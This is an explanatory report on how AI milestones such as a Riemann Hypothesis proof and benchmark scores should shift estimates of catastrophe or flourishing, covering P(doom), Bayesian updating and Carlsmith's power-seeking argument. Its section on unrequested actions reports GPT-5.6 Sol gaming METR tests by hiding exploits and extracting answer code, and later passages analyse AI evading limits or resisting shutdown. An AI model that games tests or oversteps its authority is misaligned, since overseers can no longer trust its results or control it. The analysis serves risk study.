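# Should AI milestones change the estimated odds of catastrophe or flourishing?

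## What does it mean to tie an AI milestone to catastrophe or flourishing?

People who think about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will kill or permanently disempower humanity, and the probability that it will make most lives far better. An AI milestone is the first time a system achieves a specified goal, such as a high score on a hard test or a proof of an open conjecture. After a milestone, some people raise their probability of catastrophe, others raise their probability of a very good future, and many change neither. Who is right depends partly on what the system did and partly on which outcome each person has in mind.

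A recent case shows how differently people can interpret a milestone. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Nobody yet understands the proof well. Alpöge tried to write a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics.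 It Will Change Everything* quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasts on the site Metaculus still put a proof in 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many users there let old forecasts go stale, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the proof was a huge surprise, even though OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on open problems only six weeks before.

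Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called the hypothesis the "coal mine canary" for dangerous AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a large stock of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is not weapons-grade but comes from a process that may soon get there. He reasoned that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Alpöge saw "one dawn across science of something far greater", and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude* quotes his hope for "the miracles that lie ahead". Understanding AI raises a less dramatic possibility, that this kind of intelligence may not reach far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in number theory and still struggle to plan a wedding.

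Yudkowsky and Alpöge both expect the ability to spread to other fields, so their views here are closer to each other than either is to the sceptic's. They disagree about what happens once it spreads. The proof provides some evidence about whether the ability will spread, but it gives very little evidence about what a system with such abilities would do, or what people would do with it.

### Credences and outcomes

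A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. A credence in AI catastrophe expresses confidence rather than an observed failure rate, because there is no record of earlier civilisations that built superhuman AI.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose two people agree that powerful AI, if anyone builds it by 2050, has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. One gives a 50% chance that somebody will build it by then, and the other gives 90%. Their overall probabilities of such a catastrophe are 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% and 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. If a milestone then persuades the first person that powerful AI is close, her overall probability rises toward 18%, although she has learned nothing about whether such a system would be dangerous. Yudkowsky's uranium comparison works mostly in this way. He already believed the end product would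 be deadly, and he concluded from the proof that it was nearer.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the surveys that later sections report, a global catastrophe means the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. An event can be one without being the other. An engineered plague that killed one person in eight would be only a global catastrophe if the world then recovered. It would be an existential catastrophe if machines permanently took every important decision out of human hands, even if nobody died.

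Flourishing means a future much better than the present for most people, so a 10% chance of existential catastrophe does not imply a 90% chance of flourishing. The remaining 90% also includes futures in which AI makes a few owners very rich and most people slightly poorer, or becomes a useful office tool and leaves daily life much the same. Someone might assign 10% to existential catastrophe, 30% to flourishing and 60% to outcomes in between.

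Because some outcomes fall between catastrophe and flourishing, a milestone can raise the odds of both. If the Riemann proof convinces our forecaster that AI will matter more than she thought, she might move to 15% for catastrophe, 45% for flourishing and 40% for the middle (the numbers are invented). Both extremes have become more likely, and only the middle has become less likely. If she reports only that her fear has risen, or only that her hope has, she leaves out half of the change.

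People also disagree about which futures count as catastrophe or flourishing. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz rejects what he calls "handoverism", the idea of giving the future over to AI, even if the AI is aligned with human aims. Someone who welcomed such a handover could count the same future as flourishing.

### Where P(doom) came from, and why the figures do not compare

P(doom) is usually defined as a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, the discussion site of the rationalist community, whose members like to put numbers on their beliefs. It became widely known in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI in public. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned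 with a warning about extinction.

By then speakers were using it for a whole family of quantities. As Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains, "doom" takes in terrorists who use AI to design biological weapons as well as AI systems that escape their makers' control. Some well-known figures look like this once the definitions stand beside them:

| Who, and when | Figure | Outcome | Time limit or condition |
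|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, September 2026 | over 10% | human extinction | within the next decade |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher, April 2023 | about 50% | humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | within ten years of building powerful AI |
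| Paul Christiano, same statement | about 20% | human extinction | as a result of building powerful AI |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | median 5%, mean 14.4% | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | within 100 years |

The figures in the second column aren't comparable enough to rank these people by pessimism. Christiano gave two numbers at once, one more than double the other, because he was answering two questions. The survey's mean is nearly three times its median, which happens when a minority gives very high answers. Hinton's own impression is over 50%, but he settles on 10 to 20% after allowing for what other experts think. Newspapers usually print the second figure without mentioning that adjustment.

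Few people who give a P(doom) say whether it assumes that anyone will respond to the danger. If an alarming milestone frightened governments into acting, it could lower an estimate that accounts for human reactions while raising one that assumes business as usual. Inside AI labs, Axios observes, 10% can also be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A change in one person's estimate is probably more informative than a comparison between two people's, provided that person keeps the definition fixed.

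### Four kinds of milestone

The word "milestone" covers as many different things as "doom". An AI system may earn a test score, finish a long task alone, complete a real project, or pursue a goal by taking an action that nobody requested. News coverage tends to treat these as the same, but they bear on different parts of the argument.

A test score records performance on problems that somebody wrote to measure it. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of abstract puzzle environments that tests how efficiently a system picks up new skills. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the test, with a score of 99.9%. The same model scored 62.7% with the neutral Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and the puzzles and helps the model keep track of what it has tried. The higher score came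 from a "Provider Adapter" harness, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes as a proprietary layer that rival developers cannot use.

The 62.7% score is the one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the 99.9% score shows what Astra could do with software that suited it. The second score is still impressive, because with that software Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers. But the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, said that even a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason as broadly as a person, because the puzzles are closed and predictable and the world is complex and open-ended.

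The standard measure of AI performance on long tasks is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

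A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long the model can work alone, as people often assume. The model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to each task, as a new hire would be, so an experienced employee would often be quicker.

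By the spring of 2026, the best models failed too few of the tasks to be measured reliably. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires enough tasks that it fails, and fewer of those remain as models improve. Since 8 May, METR has warned that its task suite is unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. A different problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) reported that the result of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat.

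On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about one work week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. The update included longer tasks, which raised the ceiling on what METR could measure, as well as tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did badly. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review.

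Unlike a long test task, a real project hasn't been tidied up beforehand. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents working alone succeeded at 46% of the company's internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These rates are modest compared with a time horizon of a work week. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He has a strong case that the charts overstate current ability, but the evidence that the gap is growing is more mixed, because OpenAI's estimates for the same two task lengths were only 23% and 13% in March.

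The Riemann proof is an awkward case. It is a real project, and a great one, but a machine could check whether the work was right, which isn't true of most projects. It was also joint work. Alpöge writes that he guided Claude to a promising starting point, and that Claude then far outpaced him near the end.

An unrequested action differs from all of these because it concerns what a system does on the way to its goal. During METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted concealed source code that detailed the expected answer. Nobody had asked it to do either. OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra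 0%. A company's test of its own product deserves some caution, but the more capable model behaved better on this measure. Milestones in ability and in conduct can therefore shift the estimated odds in opposite directions.

### Pause advocates, accelerationists and safety researchers

Three groups come up repeatedly in this report. Pause advocates want laboratories or governments to stop developing more capable AI, at least until someone can show it will stay under control. They tend to see a milestone as a sign that time is running out.

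Accelerationists want AI development to go faster because they expect it to bring cures, wealth and discoveries, and they count delay as a harm in itself. They usually see a milestone as an expected benefit that has arrived on time, and they take a milestone that passes without disaster as a reason to discount warnings about AI.

Safety researchers study how AI systems go wrong and how people can keep control of them. They tend to care more about how a system reached a goal than about the fact that it did.

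The labels describe positions and jobs, and many people fit more than one. Hubinger is a safety researcher at a company that builds some of the world's most capable models, and he says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Amodei runs that company and has published two essays urging the industry to pace itself. Christiano, who expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Mowshowitz, who still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5 for his own work, thinks that if AI rapidly speeds up its own development, it would likely kill everyone, a view he gives in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

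## How much should a milestone change a probability?

The standard way to change a credence in response to evidence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. A 10% credence in doom is the same as odds of 1 to 9. To update on a milestone, multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the milestone if doom is coming divided by its probability if doom is not coming:

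new odds of doom = old odds of doom × (probability of milestone if doom ÷ probability of milestone if no doom)

In an invented example, a forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% probability, or odds of 1:9. She thinks an AI system has a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by the end of next year if the world is heading for catastrophe, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Her reason might be that catastrophe requires very capable AI, which fast progress makes more likely. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. If a system reaches the milestone, her odds rise to 1.5:9, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 10.5, or 14.3%. The chances of a miss are 40% if the world is heading for catastrophe and 60% if it isn't, so if the year ends without the milestone, the ratio is 40 ÷ 60 and her probability falls to 6.9%.

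A milestone that everyone expected would change her estimate much less. Suppose its probability is 0.99 in doomed worlds and 0.95 in the others. The ratio is 1.04, so reaching the milestone raises her estimate from 10% to 10.4%. The table compares these two cases with two surprising milestones.

| Milestone | Probability if doom | Probability if no doom | Credence if reached | Credence if missed |
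|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Widely expected | 0.99 | 0.95 | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Surprising, equally likely either way | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10% | 10% |
| Surprising, twice as likely if doom | 0.02 | 0.01 | 18.2% | 9.9% |

A milestone that a forecaster expected should change her credence in catastrophe or flourishing very little. It can multiply that credence by at most 1 divided by the probability she gave the milestone beforehand. If she gave it 95%, her credence can grow by a factor of no more than about 1.05. A surprising milestone can justify a large change, but only if it was much more likely given one outcome than given the other.

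The Riemann proof surprised nearly everybody, so it could justify a large change in the probability of catastrophe. How large depends on how likely a proof in 2026 was in worlds that end in catastrophe and in worlds that don't. People who agree on Bayes' rule can reach different estimates because they disagree about those two probabilities. Someone who thinks the main danger is AI that automates AI research will probably say the proof was much more likely in worlds that end in catastrophe. Someone who thinks mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check the answers, will put the two probabilities close together.

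The same arithmetic works with more than two outcomes. The forecaster who began with 10% on catastrophe, 30% on flourishing and 60% on something in between moved to 15%, 45% and 40% after the proof. That update is correct if she had given the proof a 45% chance in each of the two extreme futures and a 20% chance in the middle one. Catastrophe is still a third as likely as flourishing, because the proof was evidence that AI will matter a great deal but not about whether it will go well.

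### When people expect to be more worried later

Before the year is out, the forecaster in the first example gives the milestone an overall chance of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 42%. So her credence has a 42% chance of rising to 14.3% and a 58% chance of falling to 6.9%. The average of these two values, weighted by their chances, is exactly 10%, her present credence. The two must match whatever numbers she starts with, a rule called conservation of expected evidence. If the average were higher, she would already have reason to raise her credence.

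A forecaster can still predict which way she will probably update, though people sometimes take this to mean that she can't. With the widely expected milestone, our forecaster is 95% sure that her credence will rise. The rise would be very small, and the small chance of a larger drop, to 2.2%, balances it.

The rule does count against a common pattern, though, in which people fully expect a new model to be better than the last one and still become much more worried when it comes out. Suppose a man puts the probability of doom at 10%. He thinks there is a 70% chance that within three years AI systems will run most of the research at some large laboratory. He knows that he would put doom at 30% if he saw this happen, and at 5% if it didn't. Then his probability today should be 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 5% = 22.5%. His 10% is too low because it leaves out progress that he expects but hasn't seen yet.

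If he trusts his future reaction, he should fix this by going to 22.5% now. If he thinks it would be an overreaction, he should keep his 10% and plan to discount his alarm when it comes. Similarly, someone who knows that horror films make her afraid of the dark has no reason to be afraid before she watches one. His later judgment usually deserves more trust because he will have seen more, but he may also have been swayed by the mood of everyone around him.

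Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely large rises can be. People should give at most a 50% chance to their credence ever doubling, and at most a 10% chance to its ever growing tenfold. Suppose someone at 10% gave herself a 60% chance of reaching 20%. Since credences can't be negative, her expected future credence would be at least 12%, when it should equal her current 10%.

This limit matters most for people with very low estimates. Suppose a sceptic puts doom at 0.1% and says he would go to 2% if a major government declared an emergency over AI. To be consistent, he must give such a declaration at most a 5% chance. If he thinks the chance is 20%, his estimate of doom should already be at least 0.4%. The limit applies to pessimists too. Someone 99% sure of doom should give at most a 10% chance to their estimate ever falling to 90%.

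In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. By the rule, he should have given such a rise at most an even chance when he wrote the report. One doubling doesn't show that he broke the rule, but he came to think that 5% had been too low from the start. He had put the chance of the dangerous kind of system becoming feasible by 2070 at 65%, so his overall figure implied a risk of only about 8% if it did. He realised that he would be more frightened than that when he actually faced such a system.

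The rule describes how a perfectly consistent reasoner's credences change. People aren't perfectly consistent, so when an old estimate was wrong, it makes sense to correct it all at once. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, a far wider range than most of the updates in the table above. If someone's P(doom) rises from 8% to 10% in the week of a big announcement, the announcement may have had little to do with it.

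Repeated swings are harder to justify. Suppose someone moves from 20% to 30% on alarming news and back to 20% on reassuring news. If their probabilities are consistent, they can give each rise at most a two-thirds chance and each fall at most a seven-eighths chance, so the chance of ten such round trips in a row is under half a percent. People who expect their estimate to rise and fall with the news over the next year would do better to settle on a probability in between.

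### Counting the same evidence several times

Milestones tend to occur together. For example, a company launches a model that sets records on five tests of mathematics and coding the same day. Suppose each record, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the five ratios gives 7.6, which would raise our forecaster's probability from 10% to 46%.

That would be right only if the tests were independent within each kind of world. They almost certainly aren't, because the same underlying ability helps with all five. Once the model has set the first record, she should expect it to do well on the second in any world. If the chance of the second record, given the first, is 0.95 in doomed worlds and 0.92 in others, its ratio is just 1.03, and it raises her probability only from 14.3% to 14.7%. In general, she should work out the ratio for each new milestone given the earlier ones.

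GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 provide little more evidence about the model's ability than one score would, since only the software around the model differed. The Riemann proof and OpenAI's earlier batch of mathematical manuscripts also provide overlapping evidence about whether AI can do research mathematics. The proof was a much greater achievement, but anyone who had already updated heavily on the manuscripts had less to learn from it on that question.

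Reactions to a milestone also overlap as evidence. If ten researchers say on the same day that the same proof alarmed them, they have mostly given ten readings of one piece of evidence. Their alarm adds something new only to the extent that they know things the public doesn't. A different kind of test, such as one that measures how a model behaves when nobody seems to be watching, overlaps much less with a mathematics score and so can add more information.

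### Sooner, or more likely?

A milestone can bring an outcome closer without making it more likely to happen eventually. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody will eventually build superhuman AI and, if they do, a 20% chance that it will cause a catastrophe soon afterwards. Her probability that such a catastrophe ever happens is therefore 18%. She thinks there is a 35% chance of superhuman AI by 2040, so her probability of catastrophe by about then is 7%. A milestone then persuades her that progress is faster than she thought, and she raises the 35% to 70%. Her probability of catastrophe by about 2040 doubles to 14%, but her probability that it ever happens stays at 18%.

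Both figures accurately reflect her view, and a newspaper could report either that her fears had doubled or that they hadn't changed. Hubinger's estimate covers only the next decade, so news about the speed of progress should affect it strongly. Christiano's estimates assume that somebody builds powerful AI, so the date when that happens hardly affects them.

Updating on a milestone is more complicated if superintelligence is more dangerous the earlier it arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, adds up for as long as people are exposed to it. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence, and its size depends on how well people have prepared. McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022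 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those numbers, superintelligence that arrives ten years earlier is about ten percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Delaying superintelligence also carries risk, because a superintelligence that shared human aims could protect people from other dangers. McAleese cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the risk from natural hazards is only about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. Delay would increase total risk only if the other dangers, mostly from technologies such as synthetic biology, added more than about 1% a year.

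McAleese calls his numbers very uncertain, and the one percentage point a year is a guess about how research will go. An impressive milestone might attract more people to safety research, and researchers learn more per year once they can study systems that resemble the final ones, so having ten fewer years need not mean losing ten years of progress. Still, it's hard to see how less warning would help. Evidence that superintelligence is coming sooner should therefore probably raise the eventual probability of catastrophe somewhat, though by much less than it raises the probability of catastrophe by 2040.

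### Six premises for catastrophe

Dividing an argument about AI risk into steps makes it easier to see which part of the risk a milestone affects. The best-known argument of this kind is in Carlsmith's report. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, hacking or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain by having power over people. Each probability he gives assumes that the earlier premises are true.

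| Premise, by 2070 | 2021 figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
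| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, and he asks readers not to put too much trust in the numbers. With low and high guesses for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

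Now suppose AI reaches this level, making the first premise certain. The product of the other five is 7.9%, so someone who accepted all of the 2021 figures should move from about 5% to about 8%. This change is small, even though the milestone might be the most important event in the history of technology, because most of the doubt was about the other premises.

But a milestone can also bear on the later premises. Carlsmith was unsure of the second because narrow, specialised tools might do most useful work, leaving little reason to build systems that plan. A long project completed by a single AI agent is evidence against that possibility, while a proof from a program that could only prove theorems would be evidence for it. If the second premise becomes certain as well, the total rises to 9.9%.

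Test scores help least with the third premise. A score on a mathematics test shows very little about whether developers can tell a trustworthy system from one that merely looks trustworthy. Evidence about how systems behave bears on the premise directly, and can outweigh a lot of evidence about their ability. If the first two premises are certain, raising the probability of the third from 40% to 60% gives a total of 14.8%, and cutting it to 20% gives 4.9%. A person could therefore become certain that dangerous AI is feasible and that companies want to build it, but also learn something encouraging about how such systems behave, and end up with about the same total as the 2021 figures gave.

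The speed of AI progress affects how likely the fourth and fifth premises are. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots, harmful failures short of catastrophe, before anything did a trillion dollars of damage. He thought people might respond with recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. If abilities grow quickly, there is less time for that. So a milestone that arrives years ahead of forecasts should raise the probabilities of these two premises somewhat, while one that arrives on schedule need not. The 7.9% figure leaves this out because it assumes only that the systems become feasible by 2070, whatever the date. The last premise is mostly a question of values, and AI milestones do little to settle it.

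### Does multiplying the steps understate the risk?

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of separate steps produces estimates that are too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, praises the report but argues that its 5% may be mostly an effect of the format. He points out that people who want to seem reasonable tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.5% and three to 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. The critics call this the multi-stage fallacy.

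He found traces of it in his own answers. On a three-step version of the argument he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick numbers for the six-step version came to about 69%. His beliefs were the same both times, so the extra steps alone lowered his total by eight percentage points. Carlsmith's own three-step version gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6%, so Carlsmith's total didn't depend on the number of steps in this way. That is a weak defence, though, because Carlsmith had tried to keep his answers consistent and was by then used to thinking in six steps.

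Yudkowsky divides the fallacy into three parts, in an account that Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes in a rebuttal of the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. People give middling probabilities by habit. They forget that catastrophe may come by a route that skips some of the steps. And they don't adjust the probabilities of the later steps enough when they imagine that the early ones have happened.

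The third mistake matters most for milestones. Suppose someone gives 10% to the pessimists' whole picture of AI and 90% to a calmer one. In the pessimists' picture, superhuman AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it does, a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the calmer picture, those chances are 45% and 5%. If she is asked today how dangerous such AI would be, she might average the two pictures and answer 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%. But if it does arrive by 2040, she should trust the pessimists more than she does now, because they thought its arrival twice as likely. Her credence in their picture should rise to 18%, which makes the danger given arrival 15%. Her first answer was too low because she ignored that the AI's arrival would itself be evidence for the pessimists' picture.

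In replies printed within Soares's comments, Carlsmith agreed that common causes could link the steps, and suggested very fast progress and general human incompetence as possibilities. He was also considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, since a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage is probably one where worse can follow. But he pointed out that some claims really do require many things to be true at once, and that multiplying is the right way to estimate their probability. An example is the tiny chance that you will win the lottery and then be eaten by a shark while lightning strikes you. He thought the skill lies in choosing steps that match the real uncertainties and making any common cause a separate step. He also saw no strong connection between how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe.

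Bentham's Bulldog defends his own five-step estimate in a similar way. He gives a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that people don't shut them down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the agents can then overpower humanity. The product is 2.6%. He says that he did assume the earlier steps when estimating each later one, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many things must all be true for a scenario to happen.

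Harms replies that asserting this doesn't make it true, and that the list omits some routes to disaster, such as people gradually giving up their power in order to compete. He also shows that the same trick can make disaster look likely. If we divide the next century into years and give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, the chance of disaster over the century is 63%. Soares gives a similar example in which survival requires enough time (50% likely), an easy technical problem (75%) and a careful research culture (60%), which leaves only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that survival may not require all three.

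The critics are probably right that 5% was too low, and its author had more or less agreed within about a year. But they haven't shown that 77% is right, because anyone can get a high probability of catastrophe by listing many conditions that must all hold for us to survive. The list of premises is still useful for judging a milestone if the forecaster reconsiders the later premises each time an earlier one comes true. When the first premise comes true, she should ask who predicted that it would by now and what else those people predicted, rather than simply cross it out and read off 7.9%.

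### Could a model supply the missing numbers?

In the invented case at the start, the forecaster simply chose 0.6 and 0.4. Nobody can find the real values by counting how often a milestone came before a catastrophe, because there is no set of worlds where a catastrophe happened to count from. The obvious alternative is to study a simplified model of how AI might cause a catastrophe. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, argue that any model simple enough to study rigorously may be too simple to be informative about the risk.

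They give the example of a rocket. Alice says that her rocket will land on the Moon, and Bob says that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A crude model can help settle this, but a model in which the Moon stands still is useless because it leaves out what Alice and Bob disagree about.

Kovarik and colleagues apply the same test to the claim that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They ask what a model must contain before anyone can use it to judge the usual argument for this claim, and they take no side on whether the claim is true. The model must represent people and their wellbeing as complicated things made of smaller parts, because the argument begins with the difficulty of defining what people care about. A game with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" doesn't meet this requirement. The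 model must also represent human extinction. The AI in it must be able to take apart almost anything in its surroundings for resources. It must also have at least one way around the limits people set for it, such as persuading others to act for it, copying itself, tampering with the limits from inside the world, or using some effect its designers didn't know about.

Each requirement makes the model harder to analyse, and a model that meets all of them may be too complicated to prove much about. Experiments avoid that problem, but a realistic enough experiment might require building the kind of system people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that present scientific methods could be unable to show whether AI threatens human extinction.

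If they are right, the likelihood ratios in this debate will remain matters of judgment for some time, and a precise-looking updated probability such as 14.3% is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. They leave some room for progress. Their argument concerns AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, which may never exist. Researchers might also divide the problem into smaller questions and study each with a manageable model, and an environment too complicated for proofs can still be good for experiments.

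## Does finishing longer tasks show that an AI has goals of its own?

AI models can now finish some software tasks that would take a person a working week. This should worry forecasters more if systems that are good at long tasks also tend to acquire goals that nobody gave them. In that case, each increase in the length of tasks that models can finish is evidence of danger as well as skill, and is relevant to Carlsmith's premises about both power-seeking and feasibility.

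### Steering past obstacles

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same property. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Soares (2023) uses "wanting" to describe only what a system does, regardless of whether it feels anything. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves already wants checkmate. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but the word would start to fit if the blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

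Long tasks go wrong in ways that nobody can list beforehand, and a system that switched to a new target at each obstacle would rarely finish one. As a hypothetical example, suppose a week-long project contains 40 independent obstacles. A system that gets past each one and back on course 90% of the time will finish only 1.5% of such projects, while one that does so 98% of the time will finish 45%. A model with a 50% time horizon of a week must therefore be very good at returning to its target. Soares wrote that it would be at least an extreme surprise if AI began to succeed at long tasks without showing more of this behaviour.

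This link has a little experimental support. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a study of simple tests for AI agents, found that scores on a test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. The authors call their results preliminary, and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, which would produce a high correlation even without such a link.

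Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system may steer towards a different target from the one its developers trained it to reach. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. For most of history those wants led to children. The invention of birth control made it clear that people had never been aiming at descendants as such. An AI might similarly learn a mix of aims that merely coincided with success in training. If its developers noticed this and tried to shut it down, they would be an obstacle to those aims, and the system would already be very good at getting past obstacles.

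The link between finishing long tasks and wanting seems almost tautological, as Soares himself says. If wanting just means reaching a target despite many obstacles, then a model with a week-long time horizon wants things, but saying so adds nothing to what we knew from the time horizon. The argument for danger depends on the claim that the model's target will be the wrong one, and finishing an assigned task is, if anything, slight evidence against that claim.

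A later reviewer of Soares's post on the same site argues that the post should not add to the worries of anyone who already knew that companies were trying to build autonomous agents. The reviewer sees three ways to avoid disaster. A system could want to act with integrity more than it wants to finish its task, as many people do. Developers could build a system whose persistence doesn't extend to resisting them. Or people could keep a human involved and never build systems that pursue long tasks alone. The last option has become less realistic because OpenAI already has agents working alone on its research.

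### An engine for any goal

In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, Liron Shapira (2023) calls an AI goal-complete if it can take any goal as input and act effectively to bring it about. The term is modeled on "Turing-complete", which describes a system that, like the theoretical universal Turing machine, can carry out any computation that any other computer can.

In the 1970s the arcade game Breakout ran on circuits that engineers had designed for that game alone. Today a microwave oven or an electric toothbrush contains a general-purpose chip running a program. Shapira thinks that anyone with a deep understanding of computation could have predicted this change half a century ago. He expects a similar change in AI, with one general engine for achieving goals that is given a short description of the goal for each job. He concludes that the limits of present systems should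 not reassure anyone, just as Breakout did not show the limits of computers. He thinks humans lose power in most futures that contain such a goal-complete AI.

Readers objected that no system could be good at every goal. The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible goals, no search method beats random guessing. Most possible goals are precise arrangements of atoms that nobody would ask for. Shapira replied that real computers also fail to produce most of the outputs that a Turing machine could, and that humans can do something useful about a very wide range of goals. That seems a fair answer, but it makes goal-completeness a matter of degree, whereas Turing-completeness has an exact definition.

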